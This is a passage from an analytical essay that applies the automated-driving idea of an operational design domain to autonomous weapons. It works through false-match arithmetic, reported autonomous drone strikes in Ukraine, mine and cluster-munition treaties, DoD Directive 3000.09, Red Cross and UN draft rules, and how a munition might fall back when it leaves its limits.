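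Each set of limits has to fit inside the one before. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) describes a similar arrangement within a single machine. It divides the operating conditions among the layers of an aircraft system's design, and each layer must work properly within its own domain. With weapons, the layers would belong to different institutions, which makes it easier for a restriction to be left out when one institution passes the limits to the next.

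An order fits inside the domain only if the combination of its attribute values is permitted, as well as each value separately. Suppose the reviewing authority allows the munition to search for 30 minutes by day but only ten by night. If a commander orders a 20-minute search at night, the order is outside the domain, even though night searches are permitted and 20 minutes is permitted by day. Software at the launcher could catch this error, which a tired officer with a printed list might miss.

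The commander may narrow the limits but shouldn't widen them, because the designer holds any evidence that the weapon works outside them. ASAM's OpenODD divides responsibility for cars in much the same way. The manufacturer has to supply a defined domain, and the operator has to keep the vehicle within it. The commander can narrow only the limits that the designer made adjustable. If the munition has no duration setting, a 15-minute limit in the order won't stop it from attacking after that time.

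### How each limit reduces mistakes

The designer knows roughly how often the software makes mistakes, and the commander knows something about who is in the area. Neither can estimate the danger alone. A simple formula combines what they know, where a "look-alike" is a civilian object that the software might take for a target, such as a tractor:

Expected false matches = area searched per minute × minutes × civilian look-alikes per square kilometre × chance of a wrong match

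Suppose the munition searches one square kilometre a minute for 30 minutes, over farmland with four look-alikes per square kilometre, and wrongly matches one look-alike in 100. It will pass over 120 look-alikes and make 1.2 false matches on average. These numbers are invented to illustrate what each limit does. The last column gives the chance of at least one false match, assuming that mistakes are independent.

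| Limits | Calculation | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 × 30 × 4 × 0.01 | 1.2 | 70% |
| Five minutes instead of 30 | 1 × 5 × 4 × 0.01 | 0.2 | 18% |
| An area with 0.1 look-alikes per square kilometre | 1 × 30 × 0.1 × 0.01 | 0.03 | 3% |
| A more distinctive target type | 1 × 30 × 4 × 0.001 | 0.12 | 11% |
| All three changes | 1 × 5 × 0.1 × 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.05% |

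Each limit acts on a different factor, so their effects multiply. A munition that is only moderately good at recognising tanks could be acceptable over an empty desert for five minutes, while a much better one could be dangerous over a busy valley for an hour. This is the main argument for limiting time, area and target types together. An error rate alone, the figure a manufacturer is most likely to advertise, is therefore a poor guide to the risk to civilians.

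A limit on the number of engagements caps how many false matches can lead to attacks, but doesn't reduce the number of false matches. A munition that destroys itself in its first attack can make only one false engagement, so the expected number in the starting case falls from 1.2 to at most 0.7. A reusable drone with several missiles would have no such cap unless somebody set one.

A shorter time limit also means finding fewer real targets, which the table does not show. Suppose there is also one real target for every ten square kilometres, and the munition recognises nine in ten of them. It can expect 2.7 correct matches in 30 minutes, but only 0.45 in five. The shorter search reduces correct and false matches by the same proportion, so there are still about four false matches for every nine correct ones. A quieter area or a more distinctive target improves that ratio. If a commander keeps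 sending munitions on five-minute searches until one finds a tank, the only benefit of the time limit is fresher information.

The formula also treats mistakes as evenly spread, but software usually fails more often on some objects than on others. An average of one mistake in 100 could mean the software is nearly perfect with 99 models of tractor and always wrong about the hundredth. In a district where every farm owns the hundredth model, the munition would attack the first tractor it found. The commander needs to know which objects the software misidentifies, as well as how often it is wrong, and keep the munition away from places where those objects are common.

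### The test near Bakhmut

Two strikes in the war in Ukraine show what happens when users set some of these limits and leave out others. *New Scientist* reported one of them on 10 June 2026. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), the report describes a test two years earlier of drones set to destroy anything in a given area.

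*Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters to the front in "Terminator Mode", with no video feed and no connection to an operator. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, who spoke to a magazine at a press event hosted by Ukraine's embassy. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. Piloted drones went to look afterwards and found what he described as "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

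Niles adds in *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* that the company has not repeated the trial and that Ukrainian military officials did not respond to the magazine's questions. Officials at the event said that humans make the final decision in Ukrainian attacks. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test, and the only source for the account is a man whose business is making drones.

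Accounts of the test differ in small ways. Some place it near Bakhmut, while Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places it near Chasiv Yar, just west of Bakhmut, around mid-2024. According to that article, the drones cut their communications link and then searched for targets with AI. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that they were instructed to destroy everything they encountered.

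The claim that these were the first such killings is also uncertain. Schraagen notes that *New Scientist* reported in 2023 that Ukraine was using drones in an autonomous attack mode, and that people still argue about whether a Turkish-made Kargu-2 attacked autonomously in Libya in 2020.

The difference over instructions matters most here. The drones presumably had some kind of target profile, perhaps for people and vehicles in general, because without one the software could not tell a soldier from a bush. None of the accounts mentions a narrower profile. If Kokhanovskyy's description is right, the users limited the area and the number of drones, but did not limit the type of target in a way that would protect a civilian, a medic or a soldier trying to surrender.

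Only the choice of area could then protect civilians. In the formula, a weapon that attacks everything has a probability of 1 of wrongly matching any civilian it finds. Even in the table's quiet area, with 0.1 civilians or civilian vehicles per square kilometre, a 30-minute search would produce three false matches, so the area would have to be almost empty of civilians. Parts of the front around Bakhmut may well have been, but nobody could watch during the attack to make sure.

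The evidence also does not establish what the drones did. Ten drones flew, and the piloted drones later found two dead soldiers and a truck. Several drones may have struck the same truck, and others may have crashed or found nothing. With no video or link, there was no record of whether any of them left the chosen area.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian winged drone killed three civilians, a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48, at or near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. The *New York Times* reported on 24 August, based on the findings of Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators, that the drone had been choosing its own final target.

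Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out their reasoning. The drone, a Molniya, was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. Inside, investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials said one of the computers was unencrypted and contained terrain images for keeping the drone on course, and code listing the kinds of object it was trained to attack.

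The investigators think an operator programmed the drone to fly to one petrol station and look for propane tanks there. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get round a building close to the station and exploded nearby.

Accounts of the impact differ. The head of the regional administration said that day that a drone had hit the station, killing two people and injuring nine, according to prm.ua's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station*. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026) also says the drone struck the station. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) says it crashed into a wall and the debris killed the three victims. The later accounts draw on an examination of the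 wreckage, so the drone more likely hit the wall than the station itself. A third victim may have died after the first report.

The evidence of autonomy is fairly strong, but all of it comes from one side in the war. Meduza points out that the *New York Times* article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, although reporters photographed the computers in two other drones. A missing antenna shows that nobody was steering. The code is better evidence that the drone was choosing a target, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates would not need to recognise propane tanks.

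| Limit | Near Bakhmut, 2024 | Zaporizhzhia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | None reported | None reported |
| Area | A chosen area at the front | One petrol station |
| Target types | Everything the drones found | Propane tanks |
| Number of engagements | Ten drones | About six drones in the group |
| Civilians | No check reported | No check reported |
| Terrain | None reported | Images for navigation, but a building in the way |
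| Communications | No link | No link |

The Zaporizhzhia drone had much tighter limits on place and target than the drones near Bakhmut. It may not even meet the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, because the tanks at one named station could count as a specific group that an operator had selected. Most news reports called the drone fully autonomous. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, writes that experts believe the deaths were Russia's first without a human in the loop.

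The drone failed to reach the propane tanks, and its warhead exploded among people close to them. The narrow limits did not prevent the deaths, and the false-match formula would not have predicted them, because the drone apparently didn't mistake anything for a tank. A domain for this drone would have needed an entry on obstacles near the target and a provision for handling a live warhead when the way is blocked.

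The larger problem was the lack of a limit on civilian presence. The attack took place in the afternoon at a petrol station in a city. If the drone had flown better, cleared the building and hit the propane, it might have killed more people. Applying the limit did not require a sensor on the drone, because anyone choosing a petrol station as a target could have expected people to be there.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, asks who intended the three deaths and observes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". He worries that this will let them escape responsibility, since software learns what a category looks like without anyone showing it the actual object it will attack. This is a difficulty for the drones near Bakhmut, whose users could not have known what they would find, but much less of one in Zaporizhzhia, where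 the operators chose the station themselves.

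## Do existing laws and policies already set such bounds?

Governments were limiting how long, where and against what weapons could operate on their own long before engineers defined operational design domains for cars. They agreed a treaty on sea mines in 1907, 107 years before SAE International first issued J3016. Later treaties covered landmines and cluster munitions, and the Pentagon has had a policy on autonomous weapons in general since 2012. Diplomats are now debating whether to write similar limits into a new treaty.

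### Mines that go dead

In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies laid mines that broke loose, drifted and went on sinking civilian ships after the fighting had ended. States responded with Hague Convention VIII (1907), which covers "automatic submarine contact mines", the kind that explodes when a ship touches it. Its first article bans:

- laying a drifting mine, unless its builders made it become harmless within an hour of the moment when the person who laid it loses control of it
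- laying an anchored mine that stays live after breaking loose from its mooring
- using a torpedo that stays live after missing its target

Each ban corresponds to a limit in an operational design domain. The drifting mine has a time limit that starts at a stated moment, and the torpedo is limited to one engagement. The anchored mine is the closest match, because its cable confines it to one spot. If the cable breaks, the mine leaves its domain, and its fallback is to disarm. This requires no software, because the cable's tension can hold a switch that keeps the mine armed only while it is moored.

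Other articles limit how navies use their mines. Navies may not lay mines off an enemy's coast with the sole aim of stopping merchant ships. They must take every possible precaution to protect peaceful shipping, and if they stop watching an anchored minefield, they must announce the danger zone as soon as military needs allow. These rules are easier to evade, because a navy can nearly always claim a second aim or military need.

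The treaty did little to restrain navies in the First World War. It applied only if every belligerent had joined it, and Russia had not. Its wording also became outdated. By the Second World War, navies were laying mines that detected a ship's magnetic field and needed no contact. The San Remo Manual (1994), an unofficial expert restatement of the law of naval warfare, applies the duty to neutralise stray mines to every kind of mine. A treaty on autonomous weapons could become outdated in the same way if it described today's sensors and software rather than the limits within which a weapon must operate.

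### Thirty days, 120 days or a fence

States set numerical reliability requirements in 1996, when they amended the mines protocol of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. The amended protocol covers mines on land and distinguishes self-destruction, in which a mine blows itself up after a set time, from self-deactivation, in which a mine stops working because an essential part, such as the battery, runs out permanently.

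The strictest numerical limits apply to anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. No more than 10% may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than 0.1% may still work as mines after 120 days. If 10% fail to self-destruct, a back-up must therefore disable at least 99 of every 100 that remain.

The mines protocol limits how often the fallback may fail and requires a second mechanism for when it does. J3016 has no equivalent, because it defines a minimal risk condition without specifying how often a car must reach one.

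An army that lays anti-personnel mines by hand does not need either mechanism if it marks the mined area, has soldiers monitor it, keeps civilians out with a fence or something similar, and clears the mines before abandoning the area. The protocol therefore lets an army choose between a limit on time and a limit on who can enter. Driverless airport shuttles also depend on barriers to keep people out.

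Scattered anti-vehicle mines have looser rules. They need a self-destruct or similar mechanism only "to the extent feasible", and the protocol sets no percentages for them. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 goes further by prohibiting a type of target profile. It bans mines designed to explode because of the presence, proximity or contact of a person, but not mines that respond only to vehicles. The United States, Russia and China never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but all three accepted the 1996 protocol and its figures.

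### Shells that look for one vehicle

The Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) bans weapons that scatter small bombs, called submunitions, over an area. It exempts a munition that meets all of these conditions:

- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
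- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The exemption lets member states keep certain sensor-fuzed weapons. Germany's SMArt 155 artillery shell, for example, releases two submunitions that spin as they descend and scan the ground with radar and heat sensors. Each submunition fires a metal slug down through the roof of a vehicle if it detects one, and otherwise destroys itself. An American counterpart, the CBU-97 bomb, carries 40 such warheads and so fails the first condition.

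These conditions cap the number of engagements and require two fallbacks, but they barely restrict the type of target. A "single target object" could be a tractor. The treaty was meant to prevent the indiscriminate effects of scattering bombs and the danger from duds, and the conditions address both. They don't restrict where anyone may fire the shell, so a commander who aimed one at a busy town would break the general law of war but not this treaty.

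### What the Pentagon's directive requires

Directive 3000.09 does not cover mines. For the weapons it covers, the Department of Defense requires enough testing, training and doctrine to give "sufficient confidence" that each weapon will finish its engagements within a period, an area and other relevant constraints that match the intentions of the commander and operator. If the weapon can't do this, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing.

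| Requirement in the directive | Nearest idea in driving | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Finish engagements within a period, an area and other constraints | Operational design domain | The commander's intentions supply the values |
| Otherwise end the engagement | Fallback by the system | No stable, stopped state follows automatically |
| Or obtain more operator input | Takeover request | Works only with a link to the operator |
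| Hold a new senior review if targets, environment or expected countermeasures change substantially | Extending a domain | Three senior officials must approve |
| Use the weapon as designed, tested and approved | Keeping a car within its domain | Binds commanders as well as operators |

The largest difference is in the first row. A car's manufacturer specifies numerical limits for the car's domain, such as 60 km/h, while the directive gives no figures for time or distance. It requires that the weapon be able to stay within whatever limits its users intend, which makes sense for a policy that covers everything from ship defences to drones.

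But a weapon that matches the commander's intentions protects civilians only if the commander intended to protect them. By Kokhanovskyy's account, the users of the drones near Bakhmut wanted them to destroy everything in the chosen area. If the drones did so without leaving that area, they would have satisfied this clause. Other parts of the directive protect civilians by requiring users to follow the law of war and requiring reviewers to check that the weapon's design and the plan for using it account for risks to "non-targets".

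The department also defines reducing failures as bringing false engagements down to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not as seeking the lowest possible risk by never attacking. The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level. The 1996 mines protocol does give figures, but it covers a much narrower class of weapon.

### When tight limits change the category

Limits on time and area can also decide whether a weapon counts as autonomous. The department classes some "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous even though they lock on to a target after launch. To qualify, crews must follow procedures that maximise the chance that, when the missile's seeker switches on, the only targets in its view are ones an operator selected. If the area is small enough and the flight short enough, the missile has almost nothing else to find, and it needs no senior review.

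It is unclear how far this reasoning extends. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the hypothetical case of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. A person had selected the formation as a specific group, but the directive does not settle whether the swarm may pursue the tanks one by one.

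A car engineer would probably treat the scattering as an exit from the operational design domain, because the operator approved an attack on a formation that no longer exists. On that view, the swarm should stop or query the operator, even if it is still inside its assigned search area.

Classification also depends on intent, as it does in J3016. A semi-autonomous weapon avoids the senior review only if none of its modes is intended to work autonomously. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which could plausibly carry out a whole mission alone. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still has to approve each attack. Software could make that requirement part of the drone's design, but if only standing orders enforce it, a commander under pressure could drop it without altering the drone.

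### New targets, new review

A weapon that counts as autonomous normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and from three before fielding. A modified version of an approved weapon needs both approvals again if the algorithms, missions, operating environments, target sets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially.

This is the closest the directive comes to a written domain. To judge whether a new version falls "outside the scope of what was previously approved", somebody must have recorded that scope, including the targets and environments. An army that wanted to use a desert tank-hunting munition in farmland, or retrain it to recognise lorries, would be extending the munition's domain.

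However, the clause applies only to modified versions, so it does not cover an unmodified weapon that faces a new enemy decoy. The department covers that case with a separate duty to monitor changes in the operating environment, data and use, and to do more testing when those changes require it. "Substantially" also leaves room for judgement. A developer could produce a different weapon by making ten small changes to a target list, none of them substantial alone.

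In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review, but the general policy on testing and human judgement still applies. An army that discovers a new threat in the middle of a war can't always wait for two rounds of approval. However, the waiver also removes a check on domain extensions when commanders most want such extensions.

### The exemption for defensive guns

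Some supervised defensive weapons are exempt from the senior review. The main exemption covers weapons that attack only materiel (equipment, not people) and have an operator who can intervene. They must be defending a base with people in it, or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people aboard, against attacks that are either very fast or too numerous to handle one by one. The Phalanx is an example. A related exemption covers the supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

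The wording specifies the human's role as well as the type of target, the place and the situation, just as SAE International pairs a level with a domain. If a navy wanted to use a gun approved under this exemption against people ashore, the exemption would not cover that use, and the directive forbids commanders to use the gun that way without senior approval.

The exemption removes only the senior review. Developers must still test the weapon realistically, and lawyers must still review it. These requirements matter because an attack on materiel can kill people. In military usage, materiel includes aircraft, with or without a crew. A Patriot battery defending a base in automatic mode would probably qualify for the exemption today, and in 2003, Patriots shot down a Tornado and a Hornet, killing three people.

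### Has the directive changed in 2026?

The clauses described above come from the directive's 2023 edition, which may no longer be current. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. CSIS notes that the directive had never before had a fixed revision cycle. The deadline was 3 September, but by early December no public report of a new version had appeared, so it is uncertain whether the Pentagon missed the deadline or issued an update without publicising it.

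Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary a week after the memorandum, worried that a rapid update could put American and allied forces at risk. He asked what safeguards would apply if the revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or left commanders and operators less able to exercise judgement. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that senators have also been working on their own rules. A law would be harder to change than a directive, which the department can rewrite itself.

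The memorandum gives some idea of what an update might contain. The White House wants military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines each term. Reliability means performing as required "under given conditions", which fits the idea of an operational design domain. Robustness includes maintaining performance "outside intended operating conditions". A car that leaves its domain should usually stop safely, but for a weapon, "performance" could mean continuing to attack in conditions it was not designed for, unless the new directive rules that out.

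The 2023 edition of the directive requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", and it sets out a procedure for approving autonomous weapons. It does not require a human operator in the loop, though people have described it as if it did. A statement in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, for example, credits the directive with maintaining that a human operator "has always been in the loop".

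### What the Red Cross recommends

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes and helps to develop the law of war, set out its position in May 2021. It recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and banning those that target people, partly on ethical grounds. For all other autonomous weapons, it recommended a combination of limits on both design and use:

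- on the types of target, for example only objects that are military by nature
- on duration, geographical scope and scale
- on situations, for example only where no civilians or civilian objects are present
- on how people work with the weapon, so that they can supervise it, intervene in time and switch it off

A tank is a military object by nature, wherever it is, whereas a bridge or a lorry becomes one only when an army uses it for a military purpose. A sensor can't easily detect how somebody is using a lorry, so restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature keeps them to cases where appearance is a better guide to status. The restriction would have excluded the propane tanks at the Zaporizhzhia petrol station as targets, but it would not protect a bulldozer that fits a tank's target profile.

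The Red Cross and the UN renewed their appeal for binding rules in August 2026, and the Red Cross repeated it after a UN conference in November. Its position is stricter than the Pentagon's because it would rule out some target types and situations regardless of a commander's intent.

### The UN expert group's draft

The CCW's members assigned the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), which is open to all of them. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, records wording on which the group had provisionally agreed. No part of the text is final until the group agrees on all of it.

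The draft lists almost the same limits that a weapon's operational design domain would contain. Under the draft, states should make sure that the people responsible can anticipate and control a weapon's effects, including by restricting "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements". They should also keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and restrict it to "military objects". A further measure would prevent a system from extending its own operational design domain, because it could not significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission.

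| Limit | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Red Cross (2021) | UN draft (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | As the commander and operator intend | A limit | A limit |
| Area | As the commander and operator intend | A limit | A limit and a defined perimeter |
| Target types | Part of the senior review | No people; for example, only objects military by nature | A limit; military objects only |
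| Number of engagements | Not mentioned | A limit on scale | A limit |
| Civilians | Account for risks to non-targets | For example, use only where none are present | Minimise the likelihood of harm |
| Stopping | End the engagement or ask an operator | People can intervene and deactivate | Timely deactivation, self-destruction or both |

The draft recommends that states apply these limits ("should"), but requires them to take the limits into account ("must") when they design, develop and use weapons. Its firmest language is in a separate paragraph, which prohibits the use of a weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as the law of war requires. Supporters of the draft can point out that nobody could meet that requirement without setting some bounds. Sceptics can reply that the paragraph adds little, because the law of war already requires attackers to limit the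 effects of their weapons.

The group adopted its final report to the CCW in September 2026. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls the report heavily watered down and blames those two governments. The December draft therefore shows how far the experts had privately agreed, but states have not accepted its text.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

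The CCW's members met in Geneva for their Seventh Review Conference in November. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. But the CCW works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

Løvold, who is openly critical of the outcome, describes how the proposal shrank. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all its operative parts in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday someone proposed a "framework protocol", a term that few people in the room could explain. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft called on states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft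 no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

The conference ended on 21 November with a mandate for the expert group to draw up an instrument in 2027 and 2028. The legal news service Jurist reports that states will not decide whether the instrument is a binding protocol or a non-binding framework until it has been drafted. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, defended this as "a significant step forward" given the consensus rule. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

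### For and against a treaty

Most participating governments argue that states did not design the existing laws of war for automated targeting decisions. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that favoured negotiating one or were open to it.

The best argument for a binding rule is consistency. The law of war requires "feasible" precautions but leaves each armed force to decide what is feasible. One army could limit a loitering munition to five minutes over farmland while another let the same munition search for five hours, and both could claim to have followed the law. A binding rule would at least require every army to set a limit and justify it.

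Russia contends that existing law already governs autonomous weapons, and has argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States prefers voluntary norms. According to Just Security, American diplomats said in a 2016 statement that they had deliberately left the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" vague because the right level depends on where and how a weapon operates.

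The need for flexibility is a strong argument against fixed numbers. The one-hour limit of 1907 suits a drifting mine, but it is too long for an armed drone over a town and too short for a ship's gun that has to guard the crew all night. Flexibility is a weaker argument against a duty to set some limit for each attack, because the commander would still choose the value. The UN draft takes that approach and contains no numbers.

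The mines protocol is also evidence that major powers can accept detailed limits. The United States, Russia and China all agreed to its percentages, in the same forum and under the same consensus rule. But a mine's self-destruction timer is a simple device, and engineers can count how often it works. It is harder to set a percentage for software that has to recognise a tank in unfamiliar terrain, and governments may be unwilling to reveal how well their software does this.

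States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as the supporters of the landmine and cluster munition bans did. Løvold thinks they now have to. They could agree on stricter rules there, but probably without the United States and Russia, which stayed out of both earlier treaties. They would have to choose between a strict rule for states that may never build such weapons and a weaker one that the main developers might accept.

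### Limits on design and limits on use

An operational design domain is a property of the machine, but many of the limits in weapons law restrict how commanders use the machine. For cars, the closer equivalent to these limits is the traffic rules of a particular street.

The cluster munitions exemption depends entirely on design, so inspectors could check it by taking a shell apart, and it applies no matter who fires the shell. The Hague rule on drifting mines is similar, because it forbids laying a mine unless it is built to meet the one-hour limit. By contrast, the Hague ban on mining a coast solely to stop merchant ships depends on a navy's purpose, which inspecting the mine would not reveal. Rules of this kind can account for circumstances that no designer could foresee, such as refugees on a road, but an investigator must find out what a person knew and intended to judge whether they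 complied.

The UN draft's four limits apply primarily to how a weapon is used. They restrict "the scale of the operation", so they correspond to mission limits rather than to an operational design domain. A munition that can search for ten hours could comply if its commander limited the search to ten minutes. The draft covers design only through the general duty to take the measures into account when developing a weapon. The Red Cross recommends limits on both design and use, which would let a treaty forbid a weapon that no commander could keep within acceptable bounds.

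Directive 3000.09 connects design and use more directly by requiring senior reviewers to verify, before development begins, that a weapon's design lets it finish engagements within the time and area its users intend. The designers of a loitering munition would probably have to let users set a time limit and a boundary before launch, and include software that enforces both. A treaty could impose the same requirement without choosing a single number of minutes or kilometres, and inspectors could test whether a munition stopped attacking when its time ran out.

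## What should a weapon do when it leaves its domain?

A loitering munition whose search time has run out is still in the air with a live warhead, so its designers have to decide what it does next. An automated car has a less severe version of this problem when conditions no longer match its operational design domain. It has to detect the mismatch and then end the trip safely.

### How a car detects a domain exit

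Shakeri and other engineers use the term "domain monitoring" for comparing actual conditions with the written domain. It requires several kinds of checks because no single instrument covers every listed condition.

The simplest check that a car is within its domain compares its position with a map of the roads it may use. This works well for fixed boundaries, but roads change. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). If a map still shows the ramp as open, the car has to recognise the closure from cones and signs.

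Other checks cover the weather and the condition of the sensors. A car can measure rain and temperature, and detect ice from wheel slip or dirt covering a camera. It can also compare readings from two sensors that should both detect the same lorry. SAE International gives the example of a Level 3 car whose radar fails. The system issues a takeover request and slows the car while continuing to drive.

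The hardest thing to monitor is whether the recognition software can reliably identify what is in the image. Most of this software attaches a confidence score to each label, and a low score can serve as a warning. Engineers can also run several networks on the same image and look for disagreement, or measure how far the image differs from the training data. None of these methods is fully reliable, since a network can give a wrong label a high score.

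*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies these methods to landing aircraft by camera, points out that the written domain and the limits of the training data can differ. A car on a dry motorway at noon might meet a lorry carrying a stack of old road signs. The car is still within its written domain, but its software may never have processed anything similar. This is hard to fix because engineers often choose machine learning for tasks whose conditions nobody can fully specify.

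### Shrinking the domain

A car that stopped at every fault would stop too often, and sometimes in unsafe places. *An Automated Vehicle Safety Concept Based on Runtime Restriction* (Colwell, Phan and colleagues, 2018) proposes that the car's software instead store a description of the domain and shrink it when the car loses some of its abilities. Suppose a car may use motorways by day and night at up to 100 km/h, and one of its forward sensors fails. The software might remove night driving and all speeds above 60 km/h from the domain. By day the car could slow down and carry on, but at night it would be outside its domain and have to stop.

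The idea worked well enough for a proof of concept on a research vehicle at the University of Waterloo, which Colwell describes in *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*. Researchers have since developed it further. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes how the domain, once a fixed description of where a car may operate, is now something the car's software uses while driving, with degraded modes between normal operation and a full stop. It adds that designers still make little direct use of fallback plans when deciding what hardware a car needs.

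The same method would suit a munition that loses satellite navigation. Take the invented tank-hunter with a permitted box of 6 km by 5 km, and suppose that without GPS its position could be wrong by another 60 metres for each minute that passes. Its software could pull in every edge of the box by the possible error:

| Minutes without GPS | Possible error | Area where it may still attack |
|---|---|---|
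| 0 | None | 6 × 5 km, or 30 km² |
| 5 | 300 m | 5.4 × 4.4 km, or 23.8 km² |
| 20 | 1.2 km | 3.6 × 2.6 km, or 9.4 km² |
| 30 | 1.8 km | 2.4 × 1.4 km, or 3.4 km² |

With a fixed box, the munition could attack something 1.8 km outside the boundary after half an hour. Shrinking the box lets it keep searching the middle without that risk. The software should be able to restore the original box if GPS returns, but it should never be able to enlarge it. The method also depends on an accurate estimate of the position error, and false position signals would make that estimate wrong.

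### What a weapon can measure, infer or never observe

A munition can measure elapsed time and its position with its own instruments, and its navigation system can usually estimate how large the position error might be.

Target type is different because the weapon has to infer it. Its classifier, the software that labels sensor data, may be right 99 times in 100, but nothing on board shows which label is wrong. Designers can require a higher confidence score before an attack, but the weapon will then reject more real targets.

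A classifier's mistake can also cause the check that should catch it to fail. Suppose a munition's domain excludes civilian traffic, and its software labels a bus as an armoured personnel carrier. The software has now found a target and no civilian traffic, so the munition attacks without registering that it has left its domain. A broken clock, by contrast, would not cause a similar second error in the navigation.

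Some limits depend on facts that the weapon may be unable to observe. A camera outside a building can't show a family in the cellar. It may show a soldier lying still without showing whether he is wounded, and therefore protected, or waiting to fire. A civilian with a rifle may be guarding sheep, or may be fighting and so have lost legal protection from attack for as long as the fighting lasts. A few seconds of video often leave out the conduct and circumstances that distinguish these cases.

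A limit is therefore only as reliable as the means of checking it. A clock enforces "no attack after 30 minutes", but compliance with "no attack on a building with civilians inside" may depend entirely on what somebody knew before launch, even though the two limits look equally strict in a written domain.

When a weapon can't check one of its limits, commanders can partly solve the problem by substituting a limit that it can check. If soldiers have watched a field for an hour and seen nobody but enemy tank crews, the commander might allow attacks in that field for the next ten minutes. Similarly, restricting a car to motorways lets it rely largely on a map check instead of detecting pedestrians. The substitute fails if a family drives into the field before the ten minutes are up.

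People can't see through walls either, and a pilot dropping a bomb may have a worse view than a munition's camera. But the pilot's headquarters can draw on days of surveillance or a phone call to someone nearby, and can cancel the attack if it still isn't sure. Better sensors will help with some limits. A radar that detects breathing through a wall would show that people were inside, but not who they were.

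Where a limit of the domain remains unobservable, the only protection is to keep the weapon from crossing it, which can mean not launching the weapon. *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* makes a related argument about cars, that a complete safety case has to ensure the vehicle will not leave its domain.

### A munition has nowhere to park

A car that performs its own fallback ends up stationary, although J3016 lets it drive back to its depot first and temporarily leave its domain on the way. A winged munition, however, would fall if it stopped in the air.

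Its first step should be to give up the ability to attack while it keeps flying. A munition that has drifted out of its permitted box may need to cross several more kilometres of forbidden ground to get home, so it needs a wider domain for flying than for attacking. What it does next involves a trade-off:

- **Circling** gives an operator time to reply, but uses fuel and only postpones the decision.
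- **Returning** saves the munition, but requires a way to land and takes an armed aircraft back over friendly troops, who may shoot at it.
- **Coming down in a chosen place** works if the place is empty. It can leave an unexploded warhead for a child to find or an intact computer for the enemy to study.
- **Self-destruction** requires little more than a timer and a working fuze, but fragments fall on whatever is below.

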